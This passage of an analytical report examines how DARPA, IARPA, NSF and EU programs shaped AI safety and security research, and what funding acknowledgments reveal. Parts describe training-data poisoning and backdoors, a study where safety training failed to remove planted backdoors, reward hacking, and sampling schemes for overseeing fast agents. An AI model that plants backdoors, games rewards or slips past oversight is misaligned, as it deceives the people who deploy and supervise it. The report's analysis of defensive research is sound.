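This is alarming because the number of files an attacker needs to poison is constant. If 500 files are enough at any size, a larger dataset doesn't make the attack any harder, but it makes the bad files much harder to find. In a dataset of a billion files, they would be 0.00005 percent of the total. If the attacker instead had to poison 0.1 percent of the data, a dataset of a million files would need 1,000 bad ones, and a dataset of a billion would need a million.

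So DARPA is asking for ways to limit the damage, including a provable bound on how much a suspect part of the training data can influence the model. One known technique gives such a bound for classifiers. Engineers split the data into 101 parts by a fixed rule, train a separate model on each part, and let the models vote. Each planted file ends up in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. If 71 models vote "hostile" and 30 vote "friendly," then 20 planted files can at worst change the vote to 51 against 50. The answer is certain to remain "hostile," even if nobody finds the files or knows the trigger.

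However, each model learns from only about 1 percent of the data, so it will be weaker, and the 500 files in the earlier example would reach nearly every part. The technique is still far from able to protect a large language model, which is presumably why the problem is on the list. DARPA also invites new training methods and tests that detect a backdoor's effects when the poisoned data can't be found. Teams have to state their threat model, including the stage of training at which the attacker gains access.

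### The terms

DARPA calls the projects Project Ventures. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million, including overhead, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform. The larger SLES grants paid the same amount over up to four years.

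The other terms are stricter than those of an ordinary grant:

- **Intellectual property.** Teams share their results with the forum's members, preferably under a permissive open-source license. DARPA told universities that could not accept this not to respond.
- **Models and computing.** Teams get cloud computing and credits for using frontier models, which do not count toward the budget cap.
- **People.** Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers may take part if the sponsors approve them.
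- **Applications.** Each university may submit one five-page abstract per round, on one challenge.

The last rule gives MIT, with its many AI groups, the same single entry as a small college. Researchers may join any number of other universities' teams, which reduces the effect. Each university also had three weeks to submit a single response to the request for information. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) gave researchers until June 16 to describe their relevant achievements in 250 words, so that the university could combine the answers by June 22. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

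Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the applications. It passes them to a Governing Council, which picks teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates the subcontracts, and a year later the teams demonstrate their results to the Council. Although NSF is a sponsor, GovSignals does not list NSF's usual panels of academic reviewers among the steps.

A year is short for university research. XAI's teams had four years. A team that must first hire a postdoctoral researcher could lose months, so groups with work already under way will have a large advantage.

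### Progress so far

GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, no open challenges, no active projects and no published results. The same page answers applicants' questions about the first call for abstracts, so that call has already gone out. Neither GovSignals nor DARPA's program page gives a date for the first Pitch Day or identifies a winning team. GovSignals expects new calls about every six months.

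AI Forge will make few awards compared with the interest in it. The $40 million that the Department of War attaches to the program would pay for 26 projects at the first-round cap, with nothing left for administration. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's spending on AI research, which a September 2026 executive order requires it to call "super intelligence," at more than $700 million a year. AI Forge's total is less than 6 percent of that annual amount.

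### Do companies neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies the program by saying that the problems lack an immediate commercial payoff, so companies do not focus on them and they remain "underfunded and under-explored." This claim is hard to test because AI companies don't generally publish how much they spend on these problems, so there is no reliable total to compare with the $40 million.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Most of the 15 problems would matter to any company that sells agents. A bank won't let an agent handle customers' accounts if a stranger can hijack it with hidden instructions, so a developer that can't prevent this loses the sale. Sandboxes, audit trails and ways to stop a misbehaving agent have similar commercial value. Companies also help fund Britain's Alignment Project, which covers some of the same problems.

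The military is also a customer for AI. The Department of War says that companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft will deploy their systems on its classified networks, and that more than 1.3 million of its personnel have used its AI platform. By writing requirements into its contracts, a buyer that large could make it profitable for companies to meet them.

NSF, one of the sponsors, says the program is based on the principle that "precompetitive" research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Rivals are willing to share such research because it comes before the stage at which they compete. This suggests a better version of DARPA's premise, in which the research has benefits but no single company can capture enough of them.

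Suppose a new testing method would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of eight companies. Together they would gain $32 million, but none would spend $10 million to gain $4 million, so public money makes sense. If the method were worth $12 million to each, any of them might develop it alone, and a grant would mostly replace private spending.

By this reasoning, the case for AI Forge varies by challenge. The case is good for common benchmarks, which help everyone and are more credible when no vendor owns them, and for keeping an agent from leaking data between classification levels, which few customers outside government need. When the Action Plan came out, Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS wanted the program to cover interactions among many agents, especially areas that industry neglects, and one of the challenges covers such interactions. The case is weaker for correcting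 an agent at runtime, because companies need that for their own products, though open licensing could make public a solution that a company might have kept to itself.

Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, argues in NSF's announcement that some research needs both the companies' scale and the universities' depth, and is difficult to pursue in either place alone. That is more persuasive than the claim about payoff, because $1.5 million for a year pays for only a small team, and academics can't build a frontier model on a grant. But it makes the program's value depend on the kind of access the companies give. Credits normally let a researcher send questions to a model without seeing its internal signals. A team working on causal interpretability needs those signals, so unless a company opens its model, the team will have to use the cloud computers to study one whose weights are already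 public.

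## How did military and regulatory motives shape the problems universities studied?

Sponsors' motives determined which failures universities studied and which methods they could use. Defense agencies paid for work that would help people who operate, buy or deploy AI systems, whereas European law also protects the people those systems make decisions about. Before 2023, American agencies rarely asked for research on systems that pursue the wrong aims, mislead their supervisors or outperform them, partly because such systems were rarer and partly because sponsors tended to fund research on what they expected to use soon. AI Forge covers all three problems but defines them from the operator's point of view. The official switch from "safe" to "secure" in 2025 seems to have harmed research on fairness much more than research on keeping AI under control.

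### Whose problem is it?

The table compares seven sets of calls. The Assured Autonomy row is based on DARPA's briefing for bidders, and the TrojAI row is based on the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), because that office ran the competition with IARPA.

| Call | Who needs the result | What counts as failure | Who or what causes it | How sponsors measure success |
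|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI (2016) | An analyst, or an operator testing a machine | The user relies on the system when it is wrong, or misjudges which missions suit it | A model its user can't understand, or changed conditions | The model's accuracy, and the user's understanding, decisions and trust |
| Assured Autonomy (2017) | Officials deciding whether to deploy a machine | The machine breaks a stated safety rule | Mostly surroundings unlike the training data | Size of system the tools can verify, cost of monitoring, fewer trials |
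| GARD (2019) | No particular user | A wrong output | An attacker who alters inputs or training data | Share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers |
| TrojAI (2019) | The buyer of a finished model | A wrong answer that a trigger sets off | A saboteur who reached the model before delivery | Accuracy in spotting trojans in hidden test models |
| SLES (2023) | Developers who must justify deployment | Crashes, errors, false confidence, or success at the wrong goal | Unfamiliar conditions, or what the model has learned | Evidence for a safety property that the applicant defines |
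| EU calls (2021 and 2024) | Users, and firms preparing for the AI Act | Users can't understand the output, or don't know the system has reached its limits | An opaque model or a new situation | Verifiable performance and explanations that users understand |
| AI Forge (2026) | Operators, and officials who certify systems | The system departs from its operator's intent | An attacker, or the system's own learned goals | Tests that predict behavior in real use, many of them still to be invented |

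Defense sponsors roughly assumed an operator, an outside enemy and a machine in the field, and regulatory sponsors an affected citizen and an auditor, but few of their calls for proposals included all of these elements. DARPA's XAI program, for example, involved an operator but no enemy. Its GARD program studied defense against an enemy, without an operator or military systems. DARPA combined all three defense elements in SABER, its 2025 program on attacking battlefield AI, where it defined the target as a military system that may operate in an "adversarial, contested environment."

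In Europe, the interest in explaining AI decisions to citizens and auditors comes from the AI Act. The Commission's two funding calls were mostly about the people who use AI systems, not those affected by the systems' decisions, such as a borrower who has been refused a loan.

The defense calls left out the people affected by a system's decisions. All of XAI's measures of explanation concerned the analyst or the operator, and no one had to check whether an explanation would help a truck driver whom the software had wrongly flagged. This omission matters for the science too, because people affected by a decision need different explanations from those who use the system. An analyst has to decide whether an alert is wrong, so a good explanation exposes weak evidence. A borrower who has been refused a loan wants to know what to contest or change, so a good explanation identifies a fact about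 her and shows what difference it made. A team could do well on XAI's measures and still have nothing useful to tell the borrower.

### How a sponsor's situation limits the method

TrojAI is the clearest example of how a sponsor's needs can rule out whole approaches. The U.S. Army Research Office assumed that the user already had the finished model and that nobody could secure its training data, which might contain a billion items. So researchers could not inspect the training data or logs, or compare the model with a copy known to be clean. They also could not explain the model's decisions to a person and let that person judge.

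The software had 24 hours to process all the hidden models, and it had to decide without human help. That allowed about 15 minutes for each of the 100 models planned for the first stage and about a minute and a half for each of the 1,000 expected later.

These limits suit an agency with many models to check and few experts to check them. But they ruled out explanations as a final product, which XAI was funding at the same time. Researchers could use explanation and visualization only as aids in building an automatic detector. A regulator who inspects one hospital system a month would probably have wanted a human examiner with full access to the data instead.

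The call shaped both what people worked on and how they worked. The Army Research Office told the winners that they were not competing with one another. They were to publish their code regularly, hold weekly meetings and share one messaging workspace. IARPA would make the workspace's records public after the program.

The military's need for speed has a similar effect in AI Forge. DARPA says national security requires AI that can act "at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight." Researchers must therefore accept that speed and study how to supervise the AI with little human effort.

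If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each check takes two seconds, checking every action before the agent proceeds would add more than five and a half hours. DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions. If those are 1 percent of the total, the delay falls to 200 seconds. Auditors could sample the other 9,900 actions afterwards, but if only one of them is bad, a 1 percent sample has a 1 in 100 chance of including it. The scheme therefore depends on correctly identifying the high-stakes actions in advance. A sponsor less concerned with speed might have funded research on when an agent should slow down.

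### What the calls left out before 2023

Critics could fairly say that the early funding calls ignored the problems that most worry people about advanced AI today, though the texts of the calls support this more for some problems than for others.

XAI was an obvious place to raise the problem of systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, because half of its test problems involved reinforcement learning, in which a system can learn to collect its reward in a way nobody wanted. Gunning wanted users to be able to predict such a system and perhaps correct its mistakes, but he did not question its goal. DARPA came closer to the problem with Assured Autonomy. In his briefing, Neema warned of "unpredictable emergent behavior," quoted a Pentagon advisory board on "unintended consequences," and invited simulations that would provoke behavior nobody had anticipated. But the program's remedy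 was to enforce a safety rule that engineers had written, which doesn't help if the rule leaves out what matters. NSF filled this gap in February 2023, when it listed a system's success at unintended objectives as a failure.

The "deception" in GARD's title refers to attackers deceiving an AI system, not to a system misleading its overseers. DARPA also excluded "AI strategy" and "agent models" from the program, unless a method from those fields helped with GARD's own problems. TrojAI came close to studying deceptive models, because a trojaned model passes its tests and then misbehaves, as a deceptive one would. But someone has to plant a trojan, and its trigger gives a detector something definite to search for. Research on trojans and on deception still shares some methods. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used language models with planted backdoors as stand-ins for deceptive ones and found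 that safety training didn't reliably remove the backdoors. NSF's 2023 call does not mention deception, although its invitation to reverse-engineer models could have covered it.

The clearest omission, which lasted through NSF's call, was the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The only hint of it in TrojAI is a remark that the test models would classify at "near-human or super-human performance." Supervision becomes a problem when no one can tell whether an answer is right, but every TrojAI test image has a known correct label. AI Forge is the first program in the table to address the problem.

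### Lack of interest, or lack of systems?

These gaps have two obvious explanations. One is that the sponsors cared about enemies and operators, and a system with bad aims of its own fitted neither concern. The other is that no such systems existed to study.

The second explanation doesn't account well for unintended aims. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley in June 2016, two months before Gunning's call, explained how a learning system could exploit its reward. That December, OpenAI described a simulated racing boat that circled, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race. These were toy problems, but so were many of the Atari games on which XAI's teams tested their ideas. NSF's wording doesn't fit a simple explanation based on new systems either. If the forum writer who described a year of negotiation with Open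 Philanthropy was right, the talks began well before ChatGPT.

It works better for deception and superior ability. Nobody in 2016 had an AI agent that could plausibly hide something from its tester. Superhuman systems existed in narrow fields, and Gunning named one, the Go program AlphaGo, on an early slide for bidders. But the rules of Go determine the winner, so a person who doesn't understand a move can still see who won.

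SABER shows the sponsors' interests most clearly. Language models were already widely used by 2025, but DARPA left them out. It said it would focus on models that classify and detect because these "will see widespread use in near-term military systems." A year later, the military was using general-purpose models widely, and AI Forge was mainly about them.

The need for measurable results probably mattered as well. DARPA and IARPA like programs they can score, and scoring requires known answers. IARPA's testers could train thousands of models with known trojans, but nobody in 2019 knew how to build a comparable set of correctly labeled models with bad aims. I would guess that this would have discouraged even a program manager who worried about the problem.

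AI Forge's wording supports both explanations. A defense agency now asks about all three problems, so military sponsorship can't have ruled them out in principle. DARPA asks how to test the automated judges that would assess superhuman AI research. It also wants to prepare for control over "future, more capable AI systems," so it is willing to pay for research on systems that don't exist yet.

The definitions reflect the sponsors' interests. DARPA describes misalignment as a divergence between an agent's learned goals and "operator intent." By that standard, an agent that faithfully carries out a reckless order is not misaligned. The guide ends with a hope for AI "aligned with our national security interests," a narrower aim than most alignment researchers would give.

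The companies at DARPA's January 2026 workshop may also have supplied some of the vocabulary, as Open Philanthropy probably did for NSF. In both programs, the new problems appeared after outsiders who already worried about them joined the discussion. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that the people who help write a call for proposals influence which problems it covers.

### How researchers respond to military money

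The best survey evidence comes from industry, not universities. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies and got 160 responses. Of the respondents, 38 percent felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

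CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* says this survey and another both found that most technology professionals were comfortable with such work. In the 2020 survey, that is true only if neutral answers count as comfort. Of the 140 people who answered the question, about 53 gave a positive answer. The response rate was 4 percent, so the views of the other 96 percent are unknown. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results a first step.

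Survey respondents were more willing to do Pentagon-funded work if the money paid only for basic research, although only 42 people answered a question that directly compared basic with applied work. About 40 percent said that defensive applications would make them more willing. The most common objections were discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology and concern about causing harm.

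DARPA called GARD basic research, excluded military datasets and paid for defenses against attacks on AI systems. A professor could work on it for four years without seeing a military image. DARPA may have had purely scientific reasons for this design, since general defenses are more useful than ones that fit a single weapon, but the design also made the program easier for academics to join.

For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon funding calls between 2007 and 2023, searched and sorted them by computer, and read a selection closely. They argue that academics are wrong to take comfort in the "basic research" label, which gives them "moral wiggle room" while the calls steer them toward military ends. For example, a 2024 fellowship offered money for "blue sky" work with no application in mind, but required it to relate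 to long-term national security needs. An Army call for research on laser sensing suggested that artillery could use it to find targets.

Widder and colleagues studied what agencies wrote, so their evidence can't show how far researchers changed their plans. They describe "mutual enlistment," in which academics aren't passive recruits and agencies also adjust their priorities to what laboratories say they can deliver. This fits DARPA, whose program managers often come from universities.

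They also noticed what they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which an agency praises its progress and then names a remaining difficulty that justifies more funding. DARPA justified two later programs, ANSR and SABER, by criticizing the limits of earlier work. But these criticisms were specific and seem true, and research normally leaves some problems unsolved. The pattern is suspicious only if agencies never conclude that a problem is solved or hopeless.

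Machine-learning researchers rarely discuss motives in their papers. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and found that 15 percent explained how the work connected to a need in society and 1 percent discussed the work's potential harms. Researchers mostly justified their work by its performance, generality and efficiency, and the papers' ties to large technology companies grew closer over the decade. A score like GARD's, which measures recovered accuracy, would have seemed natural to people trained on that literature. The study also suggests that company money influences the most visible research at least as much as Pentagon money does.

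### Old work under a new title

A researcher can also respond to a funding call by keeping an old project and changing its description. The broad theme of the 2021 European call made this easy. The control theorists who won SLES grants also stayed close to their earlier work, but they weren't necessarily relabeling it, since their field was about safety.

Relabeling old work is harder when a program has strict rules about what teams must produce. TrojAI was probably the hardest program to enter with an old project, because a detector had to run unaided on models its developers had never seen. Computer scientists in XAI had to change at least who they worked with, while NSF applicants could choose a definition of safety that suited their existing work. The evidence here is mostly anecdotal, and measuring relabeling properly would require comparing what each team published before and after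 its award.

A September 2026 executive order requires the National Science Foundation to call its AI research "super intelligence," but the new name does not in itself change any project.

### From "safe" to "secure"

American agencies used to favor gentler words. In 2017 DARPA said Assured Autonomy would make driverless vehicles and drones more predictable. In 2022 it wanted ANSR to produce AI that was "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy," and in 2023 NSF put "safe" in its program's name. The intelligence agencies had always talked about attackers, and IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) describes the threat as "intentional, malicious attacks."

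In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in outside scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute. In June the Commerce Department renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is now a partner in AI Forge, and in its guide to that program DARPA promises systems "as secure and reliable as they are capable."

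Research on failures without an attacker kept its place after officials replaced the word "safety" with "security," even though security normally means protection against someone, while safety also covers accidents. DARPA's steerability challenge is about models that learn the wrong goal with no enemy involved, a problem NSF had classed as safety in 2023. AI Forge also includes the defenses against attackers that NSF had excluded, so its list of technical problems is longer than the SLES list. In Britain, the large Alignment Project came after the institute changed its name.

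Research on AI's effects on society did much worse. AI Forge's 15 challenges do not include fairness between groups, and the American grants known to have been cancelled in 2025 included work on deepfakes, disinformation and AI literacy. A new administration in Washington changed the vocabulary and the priorities in the same few months, so the new wording probably reflected the decision rather than causing it.

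## How much of the research did the programs pay for, and which came first?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI papers that defense agencies paid for, so the programs' share of this research is unknown. The usual evidence is researchers' acknowledgments of their funders, and different ways of counting these can make the same program look large or small. The order of events is clearer. Most of the founding papers on fooling, explaining and verifying neural networks came out before the government program on the same subject could have paid for them. But the researchers behind the main explanation methods already had other Pentagon funding.

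### How to trace money through acknowledgments

Researchers normally name their funders in a short note at the end of a paper. Database companies extract these notes, pick out the agencies and grant numbers, and try to match different spellings of the same name so that analysts can count papers per funder. The journal database Web of Science began collecting the notes in August 2008 and its competitor Scopus in 2013, according to Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas (2016). Their paper, *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data*, cites a study in which more than half of the papers supported by the Austrian Science Fund were found only through acknowledgments.

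The extraction can work well for journals. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) compares database records with the funders that researchers had recorded by hand for 7,510 British cancer papers. Web of Science had about 93 percent of the funding data, and the medical database PubMed had less than half. But Paul-Hus and colleagues found consistent coverage only for journal articles and reviews, and machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences.

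Databases can also extract different funding information from the same acknowledgment. Leiden Madtrics' *Acknowledging the Difficulties* describes a case in which two databases recorded a grant number only for the US Department of Energy, while two others recorded one only for the American Heart Association.

Defense money is especially easy to miscount because it often passes through several offices. IARPA paid for TrojAI, but the Army Research Office ran the competition, so a researcher might credit either or both. Civilian funding can also be miscounted. Leiden Madtrics' *To Count or not to Count* shows that the total for the main Dutch research funder depends on whether analysts count its institutes separately.

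Even a perfect database would inherit the habits of the people who write the notes. Aagaard, Mongeon and colleagues (2021), in *Getting to the bottom of research funding*, list several reasons for caution:

- Researchers sometimes leave a funder out, for instance when two have paid for very similar work.
- Some name a prestigious funder that had little to do with the paper.
- They often omit money from their own university, which may include the professor's salary.
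- The notes rarely say how much each funder gave, so a small travel grant looks the same as a four-year contract.
- Most grants are flexible, so the work in a paper may not be the work the funder approved.

A doctoral student might spend a year on a DARPA contract and the next on an NSF grant, with computing time from Amazon and help from a professor who has a Navy award. The resulting paper would list four funders in its acknowledgments, but readers couldn't tell from that list which of them the paper depended on, or whether the student would have worked on the same problem anyway.

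### One invented field, four answers

In a hypothetical year, researchers publish 100 papers on robustness, and 30 of them list a certain program as a funder. Ten of the 30 list only that program, and the other 20 also list three other funders. Of the remaining 70 papers, 30 list one other funder each and 40 list none.

Suppose 60 of 100 papers name a funder, and one program is the only funder of 10 papers and one of four funders of another 20. Counting a paper once for every funder it names credits the program with 30 papers. Dividing the credit equally among a paper's funders gives the program 10 + 20 × ¼ = 15. To calculate the program's share, the analyst also has to decide whether to divide by all 100 papers or only by the 60 that name a funder.

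| The program's share | Of all 100 papers | Of the 60 papers that name a funder |
|---|---|---|
| One full credit for each funder | 30% | 50% |
| Credit split equally | 15% | 25% |

All four figures are correct, though a sponsor promoting its program would presumably choose 50 percent. Full credit counts some papers several times, so the 60 papers produce 10 + 80 + 30 = 120 credits. *Funding Analysis and Grant-to-Publication Linkage*, a technical guide, suggests considering split credit for this reason. An equal split is also arbitrary. If the program had paid 70 percent of the cost of the 20 shared papers, its fair share would be 10 + 14 = 24 papers. None of these numbers measures the program's counterfactual effect, which could be lower than any of them.

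### What acknowledgments show about AI

The largest study of this kind, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 51 percent of the papers listed only public or nonprofit funders, 10 percent listed a company, and 40 percent listed no funder. At the machine-learning conferences, where much of the work on robustness appears, 53 percent listed no funder. Gnewuch and Ruas substituted another conference for NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, because the Scopus data lacked it.

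Gnewuch and Ruas did not count defense agencies separately. The three funders that appeared most often in their wider network of citing and cited papers were the EU's Horizon 2020 program, with 3 percent of mentions, and the main British engineering funder and the German Research Foundation, with 1.8 percent each. Oddly, NSF is not in the top three, possibly because its mentions were split among different names. Gnewuch and Ruas describe merging the different names of each company but no similar step for public agencies. Without that step, agencies that appear under many names, as NSF and the parts of the Pentagon do, would be undercounted.

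The 10 percent for companies is probably too low as well, because a company that pays its own researchers has no grant for them to acknowledge. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports figures from a study of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers by Birhane and colleagues, which counted employment as well as funding. Of the papers from 2018 and 2019, 79 percent had authors with corporate ties, nearly double the share ten years earlier. The share with ties to the largest technology companies rose more than fivefold, to 58 percent. Highly cited papers are not a typical sample, but the gap between 10 and 79 percent suggests that many papers without a named funder had corporate support.

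Widder and colleagues studied the Pentagon's calls for research proposals, not the papers that resulted. They report that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon. Carnegie Mellon also publishes more AI safety articles than any other institution in a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). But the 42 percent covers every subject, and the university allows restricted military research in separate units, so the figure is weak evidence of who paid for the safety articles.

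### How many papers are there?

The answer depends heavily on how the research is defined. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. The yearly number grew 312 percent over that period. ETO deliberately uses a broad definition and finds the articles with a machine-learning model, which it warns sometimes picks up the wrong ones.

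*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, uses a much narrower definition. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences since 2019 as safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (two of three conferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 9 | 26 | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999 |
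| Share of accepted papers | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |

About 95 percent of these papers appeared after 2022, by which time DARPA's XAI program had ended. The biggest increase came in 2024, the first full year in which researchers could respond to ChatGPT and its successors. DARPA's spending probably doesn't explain this growth.

The narrow definition leaves out much of what DARPA paid for. The three conferences certainly accepted more than nine papers on adversarial examples in 2019, so the classifier must have put most of them in other classes. It also grouped general explainability with truthfulness and reliability in a separate class, so there is no yearly count for XAI's subject alone. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* doesn't provide one either, because it treats explainability as one cluster of safety research among several.

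The post also reports a full-text search of the safety papers for a list of organizations and funders. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 acknowledgments, and the next most common philanthropic funder in 10. The published results include no figures for DARPA, IARPA or NSF, so a professor funded only by a DARPA contract may appear to have had no funder. Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to any organization on the list.

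### The United States and China

ETO's newer data cover 2019 to 2024 and allow a rough comparison. The first row comes from its *AI safety* page, the second from its *Adversarial machine learning* page, and the third from its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The first two totals are calculated from the countries' shares.

| Subject | Articles, 2019–2024 | US share | Chinese share | Growth in US articles | Growth in Chinese articles |
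|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 66% | 365% |
| Adversarial machine learning | About 33,000 | 18% | 27% | −9% | 105% |
| Autonomy | About 23,000 | 18% | 19% | 28% | 268% |

The second row covers almost exactly the years when DARPA funded GARD and IARPA funded TrojAI. American output fell by 9 percent, while Chinese output doubled. Nine of the ten most productive institutions are in China and the tenth is in Singapore. However, American articles have more citations on average, 43 compared with 26, so the United States may have been producing fewer but more influential papers.

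This is weak evidence against the idea that the programs made the field grow. American output might have fallen further without them, and Chinese research has grown quickly in most of AI. The category may also be too broad. If it includes generative adversarial networks, an older way of producing images that has little to do with attackers, some of the American decline could be due to researchers moving away from that technique. ETO acknowledges that its subject totals can overlap and that it leaves out most work written in Chinese, so China's real share is probably higher.

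The country shares can't be compared reliably across editions. The United States had 30 percent of safety articles in ETO's previous edition and 21 percent in the current one, but ETO changed its data on authors' affiliations in between.

All five American universities in ETO's top ten for AI safety (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech) worked on XAI teams. A count of articles can't show whether DARPA's money made them more productive or DARPA picked universities that were already productive.

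### Nine landmark papers

Looking at individual papers avoids some of these problems, because their dates and funders are on record. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) raised both of the subjects that DARPA later divided between XAI and GARD. Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and found that the same altered image often fooled a second network trained on different data. They also tried adding altered images to the training data, an early version of the defense that DARPA called promising in 2019. On interpretability, they reported that single units inside a network were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

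A year later Ian Goodfellow and two Google colleagues published *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which explained the weakness by the way many tiny changes add up and gave a fast method for producing altered images. Seven later papers introduced or established other methods that matter here:

- **LIME**, by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, is the black-box explanation method that researchers later tested with Feedzai's fraud analysts.
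- **Grad-CAM**, by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer.
- **Reluplex**, by Guy Katz and colleagues, is the verifier behind the aircraft collision-warning problems in the yearly competition.
- **Network Dissection**, by David Bau and colleagues, is the MIT method that Raytheon BBN's XAI team used to label a network's units. The paper also tested Szegedy and colleagues' claim about random combinations and found that single units were easier to interpret after all.
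- **Adversarial training** in its standard form, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, trains a network on the worst altered images that a strong attack can find.
- **Randomized smoothing**, by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of an image and lets the network's answers vote. The margin of the vote gives a distance within which, with high probability, no change can alter the result.
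- **ROME**, by Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues, finds where a language model stores a fact and edits it, so that the model will, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

| Paper | First posted | Authors' employers | Main funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 | Google, New York University, Montreal, Facebook | None |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | December 2014 | Google | None |
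| LIME | February 2016 | University of Washington | Office of Naval Research; TerraSwarm, a research center that DARPA and chip companies sponsored |
| Grad-CAM | October 2016 | Georgia Tech, Facebook (later version) | NSF, Navy, Army, DARPA's XAI, companies and foundations |
| Reluplex | February 2017 | Stanford | Federal Aviation Administration, Intel |
| Network Dissection | April 2017 | MIT | NSF, a Pentagon fellowship, Toyota, Google and other companies |
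| Madry and colleagues | June 2017 | MIT | NSF, Google, Sloan Foundation |
| Randomized smoothing | February 2019 | Carnegie Mellon, Bosch | Bosch |
| ROME | February 2022 | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | DARPA (XAI and another program), Open Philanthropy, two Israeli funders |

The two papers that launched research on adversarial examples would count as unfunded in an analysis of acknowledgments, although Google paid for the work through salaries and computers. In one of them, Goodfellow and colleagues thanked people who commented on drafts and the developers of the software they used.

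The first eight papers came out before the program on their subject could have funded them. XAI's teams started in May 2017, one month after Network Dissection appeared. Randomized smoothing appeared in the same month that DARPA briefed GARD's bidders. This count is biased, since people call a paper a landmark partly because it came early, so almost any program would look late. It does show that DARPA was responding to discoveries others had made.

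Selvaraju and colleagues posted the first version of Grad-CAM seven months before XAI's teams began, but the version they published in 2017 credits an XAI grant. A database would therefore count Grad-CAM as a product of the program, even though DARPA didn't pay for the idea. It may have paid for improvements or for the time it took to revise the paper.

All four papers on explanation and interpretability acknowledge Pentagon funding, while none of the five on attacks, defenses and verification do. Nine papers are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the Pentagon's role extended beyond DARPA's named programs. Network Dissection had support from the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the "blue sky" scheme whose link to national security Widder and colleagues criticized. The Navy and DARPA had both supported LIME before DARPA used it as an example in the XAI solicitation, so defense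 support for explainability began before XAI.

### Which problems were growing before the money?

Adversarial examples were a busy research subject well before GARD, as Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 criticism of the field shows. By the time GARD began, researchers had already defined the problem, settled on a favorite test and identified poor evaluation as the field's main weakness. GARD's most likely contribution was therefore to the testing tools rather than to the number of papers.

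Research on **backdoors** began later. Researchers at New York University described them in 2017, with a stop-sign example much like the one IARPA later used to explain TrojAI. Trigger inversion also came before the TrojAI funding, in a 2019 paper by researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere. But the thousands of test models came after the funding, and a university group probably would not have trained so many.

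**Verification** existed before Assured Autonomy, and Reluplex grew out of work on aviation safety. Much of verification's growth came after the program, including the yearly competition that began in 2020. ETO's data on autonomy, the wider subject, suggest that companies mattered a great deal, with Bosch, BMW and Honda among the most prolific corporate publishers.

Explainability is the hardest case to judge. The main techniques came before DARPA's XAI program, but the program started while the subject was still small, and its 2016 announcement gave the subject a name and a budget. The EU adopted the GDPR in the same year, and deep learning was spreading into ordinary products. Any of these could have caused the growth that followed. Large user studies are most clearly tied to the program, because DARPA required them and computer scientists had rarely done them.

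**Interpretability** of language models grew much later. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. *A genealogy of AI safety*, another forum post, estimates that interpretability has received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That $1 million can't include DARPA's funding, since a single XAI team cost nearly that much in a year, or all of NSF's $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric. The post is probably right that research and funding rarely arrive at the same time, but part of this gap comes from leaving out government money.

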